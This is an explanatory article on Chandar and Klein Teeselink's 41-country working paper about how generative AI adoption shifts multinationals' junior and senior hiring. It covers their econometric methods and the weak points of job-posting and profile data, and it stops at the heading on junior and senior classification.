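# How Chandar and Klein Teeselink's 41-Country Study Measures AI's Effect on Labor Demand

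## What does the study ask, and why is the answer hard to measure?

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* is a working paper by the economists Bharat Chandar of Stanford University and Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London. Chandar's research group, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, published it on 21 September 2026. Economists circulate working papers for comment before journal publication, so the estimates in this one may still change. The paper is about how generative AI (software that writes text or computer code on request) affects labor demand, which is the number and kinds of workers firms want to employ at given wages.

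A new technology can make a firm want more of some workers and fewer of others, and theory alone does not settle which workers those are. A firm that uses AI may produce more cheaply, sell more and need more workers of every kind, which Chandar and Klein Teeselink call the productivity effect. AI may also take over some of the tasks that one type of worker used to do, or create new tasks for that type, which they call a change in task content. Whether a firm wants more or fewer junior analysts depends on the balance of these two effects. They study that balance using a sample of 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries.

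Chandar and Klein Teeselink's main finding is that when a multinational company adopts generative AI, the junior share of staff at its foreign affiliates (the parts of the company outside its home country) falls relative to comparable affiliates of companies that have not adopted it. Most of the shift comes from growth in the number of senior employees, and less from a fall in the number of juniors.

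### Why adopters and non-adopters are hard to compare

Firms choose whether and when to use AI, and early adopters tend to be unusual in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate AI's effect on employment. In an invented example, two groups of firms each employ 1,000 people at the start of 2021. The first group is growing by 80 workers a year and the second by 20. The first group adopts AI at the start of 2023. The table shows headcounts for two cases, one in which AI has no effect on employment and one in which it reduces the adopters' growth by 30 workers a year.

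| | Start of 2021 | Start of 2023 | Start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters, if AI has no effect | 1,000 | 1,160 | 1,320 |
| Adopters, if AI slows growth | 1,000 | 1,160 | 1,260 |
| Non-adopters | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1,080 |

In the first case, adopters gain 160 workers after 2023 and non-adopters gain 40. An analyst who compares the two groups would attribute 120 new jobs to AI, although it created none. In the second case, AI eliminates 60 jobs at the adopters over two years, but they still gain 60 more workers than the non-adopters, so the same analyst would report that AI added 60 jobs. The same error can affect estimates of the junior share. If the expanding firms were also moving into more complicated lines of business and hiring experienced people to run them, their junior share would fall even without AI.

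Firms that adopt AI do differ in this way. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used licensing records for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms. Before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023, the firms that later adopted it were already larger, hired more workers each month, and had more technical staff and a lower share of juniors. Studies that measure adoption in other ways found similar differences. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found higher AI use at younger and more productive firms. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, used spending records from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, and found that adopters were already larger and growing faster than non-adopters.

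Comparing adopters before and after they adopt AI does not solve the problem, because it mixes AI's effect with the effects of other changes in the economy. Technical hiring at the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's launch, as the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Even among firms that never adopted Copilot during the study, the average monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

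### The statistical terms, with one household example

Economists have standard tools for this kind of problem, and the question of whether a smart thermostat reduces a household's gas use is enough to explain them.

Suppose households that buy a smart thermostat go from using 120 units of gas a month to 105, a fall of 15. Over the same period, households without one go from 100 units to 92, a fall of 8, perhaps because the winter was mild. **Difference-in-differences** subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an estimated thermostat effect of 7 units. The subtraction removes the effect of the mild winter, which both groups experienced, and the difference in how much gas they used to begin with.

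Results of this kind are relative, and press accounts do not always make that clear. A Bloomberg story in Business Standard, *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), presents the paper's estimates as rises and falls over five years at companies adopting AI, but Chandar and Klein Teeselink's abstract describes a change relative to control affiliates. A group of workers can grow in number at adopting firms and still show a relative decline if it grew faster at the control affiliates.

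An **event study** repeats the comparison for each period, counting from the event. In the thermostat example, it measures the gap in gas use between the two groups in each month before and after installation. The later months show whether savings arrive at once or build up. The earlier months show whether the buyers' gas use was already falling faster than everyone else's before installation, a decline the thermostat cannot have caused.

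Both methods depend on **parallel trends**, the assumption that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event. This can never be fully tested, because nobody can observe how much energy the buyers would have used without their thermostats. A steady gap between the groups in the earlier months only makes the assumption more believable. It fails if the buyers were also more likely to insulate their lofts that autumn. It also fails in the table above, where comparing growth with growth was a difference-in-differences that gave the wrong answer.

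Raymond and Dillon show how misleading it can be to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. They compared eventual Copilot adopters with firms that never adopted it, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the other firms, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. Both results came from a hiring surge that predated Copilot. Adopters had hired unusually heavily in 2021, and hiring then slowed, but the people hired during the surge stayed. A researcher who took these differences as the effect of AI would have found a negative effect using hiring data and a positive one using headcount data.

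One possible solution is to compare each firm with its own past. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, did this for Denmark, where adopters were larger and employed more workers in occupations suited to AI. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, measured how far its employment later departed from that trend, and compared adopters with non-adopters. This accounts for firms that were growing at different but steady rates, but not for a firm that adopts AI as part of a new strategy that would have changed its hiring anyway. Bonin and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found a causal effect.

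To get past that obstacle, researchers look for an **instrument**, a source of variation that shifts adoption and affects the outcome only through adoption. Suppose the gas supplier is replacing old meters street by street, on a schedule it fixed years ago, and the fitter offers each household a smart thermostat during the visit. A year later, 50% of the visited households have one, compared with 20% of those still waiting. That difference of 30 percentage points is the first stage, the measured effect of the instrument on adoption. If average gas use has fallen by 1.5 units more in the visited streets than in the waiting streets, and the visit led only 30 in every 100 households to adopt a thermostat, the effect per thermostat is 1.5 divided by 0.30, or 5 units. This is less than the 7 units from the simple comparison, as one would expect if keen savers had been buying thermostats on their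 own. The estimate covers only households that took a thermostat because the fitter came, not those that would have bought one anyway or would never accept one.

The division is valid only under the **exclusion restriction**, the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through adoption. If the fitter also services the boiler, or the new meter records less gas than the old one, part of the 1.5 units has nothing to do with thermostats. No calculation can rule out such side effects, but some checks can help. For example, if there are none, meter visits in the years before the fitter carried thermostats should not have changed gas use. The method also still assumes parallel trends, but now between streets visited early and streets visited late, which is easier to accept than parallel trends between people who want thermostats and people who don't.

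Raymond and Dillon did something close to this example. Their instrument was the date of each firm's next contract review with GitHub, as of December 2022. The review date affects adoption because a large company can approve a new tool more easily when its lawyers and purchasing staff are already meeting the supplier. A year after the review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms whose review was still to come. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, which supports the exclusion restriction. Chandar and Klein Teeselink call their own method an "instrumented event study", a period-by-period comparison in which an instrument supplies the variation in adoption. They apply it to foreign affiliates.

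### Why the authors wanted data on adoption by firms

All of these methods require knowing which firms use AI and when they started, which economists mostly did not know until recently. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, much of the research on AI and labor demand ranks occupations or industries by how likely AI is to affect them, then compares their employment trends. The ranking usually uses an AI exposure score, which rates the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

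Chandar had used this approach himself in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a 2025 paper with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen. The paper used US payroll data and found that employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs such as software development and customer service. In a review of the field that October, *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) argued that exposure scores are better than their reputation, noting that one well-known set correlated closely with actual use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. He also reported that the "Canaries" result held after excluding technology firms and computer jobs, and when comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. But he acknowledged its limit: "We do not have an experiment varying AI adoption."

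Exposure scores are assigned to occupations, so two accounting firms with the same mix of staff get the same score even if one uses AI daily and the other has banned it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed US workers and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in who uses generative AI, and that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use it. Hiring in exposed occupations can also fall for reasons other than AI. Raymond and Dillon estimate that downturns specific to technical occupations account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. A researcher comparing programmers with less exposed workers could easily attribute that part of the fall to AI.

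In his review, Chandar therefore gave high priority to better data on when individual firms adopt AI, which would let researchers track employment at a firm before and after adoption. He wrote that an experiment would be even better, such as an AI company offering discounts to randomly chosen firms. The few existing studies that measured adoption by firms had reached different conclusions. Hosseini and Lichtinger had found that employment of young workers declined at US firms that adopted AI, with some differences already visible before adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard had found no difference in entry-level hiring between adopters and other firms in Denmark. Chandar could not tell whether the countries, the measures of adoption or the statistical methods explained the conflicting results.

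Part of the difficulty is deciding what "adopting" AI means. A firm might count as an adopter if one employee tried a chatbot once, or only when a tenth of its staff use a paid version every day. Chandar noted that adoption was close to 10% of firms in a US Census Bureau survey but about 44% in Ramp's records of business subscriptions. He also noted that the survey had a response rate of 16% and covered only AI used in producing goods or services. He thought a continuous measure would be better, such as the amount of text a firm's staff process with AI models, and he urged AI companies to share such data.

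Chandar also identified a geographical gap in his review. Outside the United States, he knew of only two studies of employment changes, the Danish one and one by Klein Teeselink, his later co-author, who had found that exposed firms and occupations in the United Kingdom had cut back entry-level hiring. Chandar's profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists how AI's effects will vary across the world as one of three subjects of his ongoing work. To study 41 countries, he and Klein Teeselink needed a sign of adoption that they could observe in all of them, and they chose the text of job advertisements. Chandar had warned in his review that studies that rely on job postings "likely miss a meaningful share of firm usage."

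## Where do the job postings and employment records come from, and whom do they miss?

Job postings can show that a company wants staff who use generative AI, but not who already works there. Chandar and Klein Teeselink therefore pair 1.25 billion postings with 154 million employment records to measure the junior share of a workforce. According to Business Standard, the data run from January 2021 to March 2026, and the 41 countries include Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom.

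The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* does not name the data supplier or 38 of the 41 countries, and it does not describe which firms and workers the sample leaves out or how postings and workers were matched to companies. The best clue to the kind of data is Klein Teeselink's earlier study of the United Kingdom, which analyzed millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, according to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). LinkedIn profiles would also suit a study of 41 countries, because people in most countries list their jobs there in much the same format. The Danish register that Bonin and colleagues used captures every wage payment, but it covers only Denmark.

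Several companies sell data of this kind. One is Revelio Labs, which draws its workforce data from professional online profiles (*AI Labor Market Tracker*, 2026). Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used Revelio's résumés and postings to study US firms. Chandar and Klein Teeselink may also have used online profiles, from Revelio or another supplier, but these sources don't establish that. If their records come from payrolls instead, missing workers and outdated entries are a much smaller worry.

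The 1.25 billion postings cover 63 months and average about 20 million a month, or nearly half a million per country per month. The 154 million employment records may represent far fewer people, because someone who has had three jobs can have three records. For example, Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, which cover 2015 to 2025, have more than 150 million employment entries for nearly 62 million workers.

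A larger dataset reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias from leaving out certain kinds of workers. The number of records also overstates how much evidence there is about AI, because adoption happens at the company level. For example, ten million records from 300 adopting companies cover only 300 adoption decisions.

### What each dataset measures

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cautions that job postings capture what employers say they want when hiring, and do not directly measure the work done inside firms or what happens to existing staff. A single posting may cover twenty vacancies or never lead to a hire. Firms also fill jobs without advertising, by promoting someone or asking employees to recommend a friend.

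The advantage of postings is their detail. A Federal Reserve (2026) note on AI and the labor market used a database of postings from the company Lightcast. The database lists each job's occupation and industry, and whether the employer asked for experience with AI. It also identifies each firm, so researchers can follow a firm's postings over time. But so many postings lack good wage information that the Federal Reserve economists did not study wages.

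Suppliers gather postings by copying them from websites. Burning Glass, now part of Lightcast, collected them from more than 45,000 job sites, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). It then removed duplicates, which are common because an employer may post the same vacancy on its own site and on several job boards. In 2020 the company added more sites, and the report warned readers not to compare its new figures directly with those of the year before. A change like that could distort the results of a study of AI adoption, because a supplier that starts collecting twice as many of a company's advertisements is more likely to find one that mentions AI, even if nothing at the company has changed.

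An employment record shows who works where. A typical profile entry might read "analyst, São Paulo office, March 2022 to June 2024". A researcher can count this as a hire in March 2022, a departure in June 2024, and one employee in the months between. The researcher can then add up an office's entries to get its headcount in any month, and use job titles to divide that headcount into junior and senior staff.

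Headcount changes much more slowly than hiring. Suppose an office has 200 employees and normally hires 20 people a year to replace the 20 who leave. If it halves its hiring, it will have 190 employees a year later, so a 50% drop in hiring reduces headcount by only 5%.

Raymond and Dillon found this kind of difference at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot. Technical hiring and postings fell, but departures did not change meaningfully and overall technical headcount did not change during the first year. Postings also did not stay open longer, as they should have if the firms had wanted just as many people but struggled to find them. This suggests that the firms wanted fewer people. Klein Teeselink's UK results also differ by measure. King's College London reported that postings for highly exposed occupations fell 23.4%, while total employment at highly exposed firms fell 4.5%. These figures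 describe different groups, so the gap between them is only a rough illustration.

An expanding company places more job advertisements, so it is more likely to mention AI in at least one of them and look like an adopter. If researchers also measured labor demand by counting advertisements, the extra advertisements would make the company's demand look high too. Using headcounts from employment records avoids this direct link, although an expanding company will still tend to have a growing headcount.

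### Matching workers and postings to affiliates

To study foreign affiliates, researchers must match each worker and job posting to a company, the group that owns it, and the country where the job is. Usually, they or their data supplier first standardize employers' names, so that different spellings and abbreviations lead to the same firm. They then use ownership records to connect subsidiaries to the parent company, and job locations to divide the group by country. A German company's employees in Brazil would then count toward its Brazilian affiliate.

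Each step can introduce errors. A Brazilian subsidiary with its own brand may look like an independent Brazilian firm. A recruitment agency may advertise a job without naming the employer. Contractors and outsourced staff may list the agency that pays them, the client they work for, or both. Counting an adopter's affiliate as a control, or a control as an adopter's affiliate, makes the two groups more alike, which usually shrinks the estimated effect of AI.

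Acquisitions cause a different problem. If a multinational buys a Polish firm with 200 employees in 2024, its Polish headcount rises by 200 without any hiring. If the acquired staff are mostly experienced, the junior share also falls. A researcher can prevent the jump by counting the Polish firm as part of the multinational in every year. But then the 2022 data include workers whom the multinational did not employ and whose managers had no part in its decisions about AI. Either choice could affect estimates of senior growth if adopters buy more firms than non-adopters do.

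### Who has an online profile

Profile data leave out everyone who has never created a profile, and the share of such people varies widely between countries. For its comparison of AI hiring in 2020, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* used countries where LinkedIn covered at least 40% of the labor force. It also included China and India despite lower coverage because of their economic importance, with a warning that the data might give a less complete picture of them. Coverage may have grown since then.

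Coverage also varies by occupation. Software engineers and consultants have more reason to keep a public profile than warehouse workers and cleaners do. Foreign affiliates of multinationals are probably covered better than the average employer in the same country, because many of their staff work in offices and look for jobs online. Even so, the data may include a factory's engineers and managers but miss most of its production workers.

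Data suppliers usually correct for uneven coverage by weighting the profiles. Suppose a country's official statistics show 1,000 software engineers and 1,000 warehouse clerks, but only 800 of the engineers and 200 of the clerks have profiles. A supplier can count each engineer's profile as 1.25 people and each clerk's as 5, so that both occupations total 1,000.

But this does not correct gaps within an occupation. If 500 of the 1,000 engineers are juniors, and the 800 profiles cover all 500 seniors but only 300 juniors, the weighted data will show 375 juniors, or 37.5% of engineers instead of 50%. Weighting by age or seniority as well would help, but it requires official figures at that level of detail for every country. Weights that fit a country's whole workforce may also be wrong for the staff of its multinationals.

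The gaps matter less if coverage stays constant. For example, if 60% of juniors have a profile every year, and those with and without profiles fare alike, a 3% fall in the number of juniors appears in the data as a 3% fall. The data can mislead when coverage changes over time, or when workers without profiles fare differently from those with them.

The second possibility matters for comparisons between countries. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found somewhat larger job losses among junior workers in richer and more digitized economies, as Business Standard reported. AI may well have had a larger effect there, but part of the difference could come from the data. If profiles in poorer countries belong mainly to graduates and managers, the data could miss job losses among juniors without profiles.

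### How late updates distort the junior share

People do not always update their profiles when they change jobs, so the most recent months of data are the least complete. Someone who started a job in February 2026, for example, may not have added it by the time a supplier collected the data. These months fill in later, because people who add a job even a year late still enter the date it began.

New entrants are especially easy to miss. A graduate in a first job may have no profile and so may not appear in the data at all, whereas an experienced manager who changes companies and forgets to update her profile still appears, but at her old employer.

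Suppose an adopter's affiliate and a control affiliate each employ 40 juniors and 60 seniors, so the true junior share is 40% at both. Profiles for past years are complete, but those for the latest month cover only 80% of the juniors and 95% of the seniors. The table gives the measured junior shares. Its last row shows the case in which juniors at the adopter update their profiles more slowly, so only 75% of them appear.

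| | Juniors in the data | Seniors in the data | Measured junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control affiliate | 32 | 57 | 36.0% |
| Adopter's affiliate, same delay | 32 | 57 | 36.0% |
| Adopter's affiliate, longer delay for juniors | 30 | 57 | 34.5% |

A researcher who looked only at the adopter would see the junior share fall by 4 percentage points when nothing had changed. In the second row, comparing the adopter with the control affiliate removes this error because both shares fall by the same amount. In the third row, the comparison still leaves a false decline of 1.5 points. That is not far below the 1.9 points that Business Standard reported as the study's estimate, although an estimate averaged over several years would contain much less of this error than one for the latest month.

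The error may also fail to cancel if the affiliates start with different junior shares. With the same delays at both, a true share of 30% appears as 26.5%, which is 3.5 points too low, while a true share of 50% appears as 45.7%, which is 4.3 points too low. Percentage changes in the number of juniors avoid this problem because, with equal delays, the data understate that number by 20% at both affiliates, whatever their mix of staff.

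Late updates can also hide a real decline. Suppose the two affiliates start with 40 juniors each, and ten leave each affiliate and promptly update their profiles. The control affiliate hires ten replacements and the adopter hires only four, but none of the new hires has updated a profile yet. The adopter now has 34 juniors and the control affiliate has 40, but the data show 30 at each. The adopter's cut in junior hiring doesn't show up because the new hires at both affiliates are missing from the data.

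Late reporting by juniors alone therefore can't explain Chandar and Klein Teeselink's main result. It would lower the measured number of juniors, but the abstract attributes most of the change in the junior share to growth in the number of seniors. Profile data could overstate that growth if, for instance, senior staff at adopters had become quicker to add new jobs and promotions, perhaps to advertise their experience with AI. Researchers could test for such reporting differences by leaving out the last six or twelve months of data to see whether the estimates change, or by collecting the same profiles again a year later.

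### A short baseline that begins in a hiring boom

The data cover the 23 months up to ChatGPT's release and the 40 months after it. The later period is long enough for slower hiring to affect headcount, unlike the first year after adoption, which Raymond and Dillon studied. The earlier period is short and unusual, because many firms were hiring rapidly as economies recovered from the pandemic. Cuello Franco (2026), an analyst at the data company CEIC, notes that the US labor market has since cooled decidedly.

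A hiring boom can distort the results long after it ends, because the juniors hired during it gain experience and become seniors. Suppose an affiliate has 40 juniors and 60 seniors at the start of 2021 and hires ten extra juniors by the end of 2022, which raises its junior share to 45.5%. By the end of 2025 it has promoted eight juniors, leaving 42 juniors and 68 seniors, a junior share of 38.2%. The number of seniors has grown by 13% since the end of 2022 and the number of juniors has fallen by 16%, even though AI has played no part.

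If control affiliates had the same hiring boom, they would show the same pattern, and the comparison would remove it. But if adopters had a bigger boom, as they did in Raymond and Dillon's study, they would have more juniors to promote later. An event study might reveal this, because the adopters' junior share would be rising relative to the controls' before adoption. But the data begin in January 2021, so researchers cannot see any earlier part of the boom or the junior share before the pandemic. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data begin in 2015, so they can compare junior employment at US firms with its level in several years before both the pandemic and generative AI.

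## How does the study decide that a firm has adopted AI?

In the abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink write that they infer a firm's adoption of generative AI from its "job advertisements that involve generative AI use". This probably means that the advertised job involves using generative AI, but it could also cover advertisements written with a chatbot.

The abstract does not explain how they recognized such advertisements, which languages they searched or how they checked the results. It also leaves out how many advertisements make a company an adopter and how they date its adoption. Each of these choices affects what the estimates mean.

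### Which advertisements count

Employers mention AI in job advertisements for many reasons, as four invented examples show. A marketing agency wants a copywriter who can draft text with ChatGPT. A software company wants an engineer to train language models that the company will sell. A bank calls itself "an AI-driven leader in finance" in an advertisement for a receptionist. A charity asks applicants not to write their cover letters with ChatGPT.

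Only the agency's advertisement is direct evidence that employees use generative AI in their work. The software company probably uses AI too, but its hiring depends on how well its AI products sell. If a study counted many such companies as adopters, growth in their senior staff could come from demand for AI products rather than a change in how people work. An engineer who builds a chatbot for an insurer's claims staff falls in between, because the engineer is building AI that the insurer will use. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's word "use" suggests that they count jobs like the copywriter's, but it's unclear how they treat the insurer's engineer.

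The advertisements from the bank and the charity are very weak evidence of AI adoption. To avoid cases like these, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, looks for AI only in job titles. The body of a posting can mention AI for reasons unrelated to the role, but an employer who puts AI in the title probably considers it central to the job. The group also ignores titles with fewer than five postings, which removes one-off mentions.

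Job titles can miss AI use, because an employer who wants an accountant to use an AI assistant will usually still call the job "accountant". Title counts can also move in a different direction from AI use. In the United States, Indeed Hiring Lab counted 264 titles with AI language in 2022 and 159 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The count rose to 822 by the first quarter of 2026. Nearly all of 2022 came before ChatGPT, so many of the 264 titles presumably described older kinds of AI, such as machine learning for forecasting.

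Searching postings for required skills is a compromise between searching job titles and searching the full text. *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studied postings from 596 US public firms that recruited explicitly for generative AI skills between 2022 and 2024. A required skill is better evidence about the job than a company's description of itself, and this approach can identify an accountant's job that requires AI skills. But it doesn't separate people who use AI from people who build it, because both need generative AI skills.

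### Finding them among 1.25 billion postings

Researchers can't read 1.25 billion advertisements, so they have to automate the search. The simplest method is to search for keywords such as "generative AI", "ChatGPT" and "large language model". A keyword search is fast and easy for others to check, but it can't distinguish a requirement from a passing mention, and some keywords have other meanings. "LLM" can mean a large language model or a law degree, so a careless search would misclassify law firms as AI adopters.

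A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, can use the words around a keyword. Running a capable classifier on every posting is expensive, so researchers often combine it with a keyword search. Hosseini and Lichtinger, for instance, searched for keywords and then used a language model to classify the postings that matched.

The search is harder across 41 countries because employers write in different languages. Brazilian employers write in Portuguese, in which "AI" becomes "IA", and many Saudi employers write in Arabic. A list of English terms would still find some matches in most countries, because product names such as ChatGPT usually stay the same and multinationals often advertise in English. But it would miss more in some countries than in others, and a translated list can miss the phrases that local employers prefer.

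Researchers usually validate this kind of search by having people read a random sample of postings and check whether the program classified them correctly. If the readers confirm 900 of 1,000 flagged postings, about 90% of the program's flags are correct. They should also read postings that the program did not flag, to see what it missed. Researchers have to do these checks separately in each major language.

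Even a very accurate program can misclassify companies. If it wrongly flags one posting in 10,000, it will produce 125,000 false flags among 1.25 billion postings, and a company with 20,000 postings will have an 86% chance of at least one. Postings also can't show whether a company really uses AI, so researchers need outside evidence for that, such as survey answers or software licenses.

### How many advertisements make an adopter?

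The simplest rule counts a firm as an adopter from its first job posting that mentions AI. But if several firms use AI to the same extent, and each of their postings has a one in 200 chance of mentioning it, the firms that post more jobs are more likely to be counted as adopters.

| Postings in a year | Chance of at least one mention |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

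The firm that posts the most jobs almost certainly counts as an adopter and the one that posts the fewest probably doesn't, although they use AI equally. A firm that doubles its postings from 100 to 200 raises its chance of counting as an adopter from 39% to 63% without changing how it uses AI.

In Indeed Hiring Lab's job-posting data, measured adoption depends strongly on firm size. Among the smallest third of firms, the adoption rate quadrupled in six years but reached only 1.3%, far below the rate among larger firms. Small firms may use less AI, but they also advertise fewer jobs, and it's unclear from postings alone how much of the gap comes from that.

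Timing is the larger problem for a study of employment. A company is most likely to cross the threshold for adoption just as it starts to expand, so an event study would show its headcount rising after "adoption" even if AI had no effect. Part of the connection between adoption and hiring is real, since Raymond and Dillon also found it in license records. But a measure based on job postings automatically strengthens that connection, because companies post more jobs when they are hiring.

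One remedy is to count a firm as an adopter only if a minimum share of its postings, such as 1%, mention AI. The firm's size then matters less, but a firm with 20 postings would still qualify with one mention, or with one misclassified posting. Researchers can also require a minimum number of mentions, which reduces accidental matches but makes it hard for small firms to qualify. They can also compare adopters only with firms that post about as many jobs.

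### Company or affiliate, and from what date?

Chandar and Klein Teeselink refer to "foreign affiliates of AI-adopting companies", which suggests that they classify the company as a whole and apply the result to its affiliates. It is unclear from the phrase which countries' job advertisements they count. If they count advertisements from every country, a hiring drive at a company's Brazilian office, for example, can make the whole company an adopter, and the Brazilian headcount will then rise just after the adoption date. Counting only advertisements from the home country would remove that direct link, but some connection would remain because companies often expand in several countries at once.

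Because the study classifies whole companies, it also counts some affiliates as part of an adopting firm before anyone there uses AI. For example, a German carmaker might advertise in Munich for designers who use image generators two years before its São Paulo sales office gets any such tools. If only 60% of adopters' affiliates used AI and no control affiliates did, a 10% effect at the affiliates using it would average 6% across all adopters' affiliates.

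It is unclear how common this is. Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Diffusion Within Multinationals*, say that researchers still know little about how AI spreads inside multinational firms and how distance affects that spread. Classifying each affiliate by its own job advertisements would capture the delay in São Paulo, but many affiliates post too few jobs for that to work. There is also an argument for classifying the whole company, because headquarters might use AI to do work that junior staff abroad used to do. This would change the foreign workforce even if the affiliate never used AI. The result would then measure the effect of belonging to a company that has adopted AI, which is not quite the same as the effect of using AI at the affiliate.

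The adoption date is similarly hard to determine, because both the month of the first qualifying advertisement and the month in which the company passes the threshold can be too late. Suppose a company's staff start using AI in January 2023, its junior share then falls by half a percentage point a year, and it first mentions AI in an advertisement in January 2024. By January 2026 the junior share has fallen by 1.5 points, but an event study that starts from the advertisement would show a fall of only 1 point. It would also show the junior share falling before "adoption", which an analyst could easily mistake for a failure of parallel trends.

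The adoption date can also be too early. A company might advertise for someone to introduce AI, then take a year to find that person and train its staff. The event study would then show no effect in the first year, and AI would seem to take longer to affect labor demand than it does.

Other sources give firmer adoption dates but also have gaps. Raymond and Dillon's license records cover a single product, so a firm whose programmers used a rival assistant would count as a non-adopter. Bonin and colleagues used an official Danish survey of firms' technology that has included questions about AI since 2022. They could date adoption only for firms that first used AI in 2023 or later, because a firm that reported using AI in the 2022 survey could have started at any time before.

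### How misclassification weakens a comparison

The method will misclassify some firms however researchers settle these questions. Some firms use AI without mentioning it in job advertisements, so the method counts them as non-adopters. It also counts firms as adopters if they advertise for AI skills but hardly use AI, perhaps because they want to look modern or because their plans failed.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms use AI, and the method flags 40% of the users and 5% of the non-users. It would then flag 120 users and 35 non-users.

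| | All firms | Firms that use AI | Share that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as adopters | 155 | 120 | 77% |
| Not flagged | 845 | 180 | 21% |

Suppose AI has raised senior employment by 10% at every firm that uses it and had no effect elsewhere. Senior employment is then 7.7% higher on average among the flagged firms, because only 77% of them use AI, and 2.1% higher among the others, because 21% of them use it too. Comparing the two groups gives a difference of 5.6 percentage points, little more than half the true effect.

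The 35 false adopters shrink the measured effect considerably, because they make up more than a fifth of the flagged group. If the method flagged no non-users, the measured effect would be 8.0%. Doubling the share of users it flags, from 40% to 80%, would raise it about as much, to 7.9%. A researcher with limited time may therefore do better to remove doubtful adopters than to search for hidden ones.

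The same arithmetic can create false differences between countries. If the method flagged only 20% of the firms that use AI in one country, perhaps because its keywords worked poorly in the local language, the same 10% effect would appear there as 3.7%. Better detection in richer economies, like better profile coverage, could therefore explain part of the larger junior job losses that Business Standard reported there. This matters less if each company has one classification for all countries, since its affiliates would then share any mistake.

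All of these figures assume that the errors are unrelated to hiring. If the method flags non-users because they are expanding, it can show an effect where none exists. For example, if AI has no effect on employment, but the 35 false adopters each increase their senior staff by 20% for other reasons while the remaining firms stay the same size, senior employment among flagged firms rises by 4.5% on average. A simple comparison would attribute that increase to AI.

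Scaling up the study's estimates by 10/5.6 would therefore be a mistake, because nobody outside the project knows its error rates, and with an instrument, misclassification can make an effect look larger rather than smaller.

### Why surveys find more adopters than postings do

Surveys give some idea of how many AI users a search of job advertisements could miss. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms use AI, compared with about 6% in Indeed Hiring Lab's posting data from late 2025. The two sources do not cover the same firms, so the difference is not a precise count of missed adopters, but it is large enough to need an explanation.

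An executive can report AI adoption in a survey just by knowing that someone in the firm uses AI. A firm counts as an adopter in job-posting data only if it is hiring, has an opening in which AI matters, and mentions AI in the advertisement. Suppose 80% of AI-using firms advertise a job in a given year, 30% of those have an opening in which AI matters, and 35% of those mention it. Then 8.4% of AI-using firms show up in the data. If 69% of all firms use AI, the measured adoption rate is 5.8%, even if no executive exaggerates and the search of the postings is free of errors.

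Employees can also start using AI without their employer deciding to adopt it. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve note, cite an August 2025 survey in which more than half of the US working-age population had used generative AI. Some of those people use it at firms that have never mentioned it in a job advertisement. Employers may also have less reason to mention AI as it becomes ordinary, just as few now ask office workers for experience with email, so a company could use more AI each year while mentioning it in fewer advertisements.

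Surveys have weaknesses too. Chandar noted that the Census Bureau's survey asked a narrow question and had a low response rate. Survey results also depend on whether small and large firms count equally. One advantage of job postings is that companies write them for applicants, not researchers, so nobody has to interpret a survey question or decide whether to respond.

Liu and Webber link job postings, which show whom employers want, to Census survey data on AI use. This can keep adoption separate from hiring, so that a firm doesn't count as an adopter just because it posts more jobs. But the Census Bureau publishes averages for groups of firms, such as industries, and not each firm's answers. Researchers who have only those averages can't compare an adopter with a non-adopter in the same industry, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink wanted to do. It would also be hard to find surveys of comparable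 quality in all 41 countries.

AI adoption should be easier to detect at multinationals than at most firms, because multinationals recruit constantly and for many kinds of jobs. A posting search probably flags well over 6% of them. But widespread AI use makes it harder to find a control group of non-users. If 69% of the firms in the example used AI, and the method still flagged 40% of users and 5% of non-users, then 95% of the flagged firms would be users, and so would 58% of the unflagged firms. A true effect of 10% would appear as only 3.6%, because most of the control group would also be using AI.

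That calculation applies the same effect to every firm that uses AI, so it probably overstates the problem with the control group. A firm where a few people occasionally ask a chatbot for help may not change its hiring at all, and would then be as good a control as a firm that has banned AI. Some evidence suggests that job postings identify the heavier users. Among the adopters that Indeed Hiring Lab identified, an average of more than 40% of postings mentioned AI, though a small firm with two postings can reach 50% with a single mention. If Chandar and Klein Teeselink's adopters are similar, their estimates describe companies that care enough about AI to recruit for it, and may not apply to the much larger group whose executives would say in a survey that they use it.

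## How are workers sorted into junior and senior?

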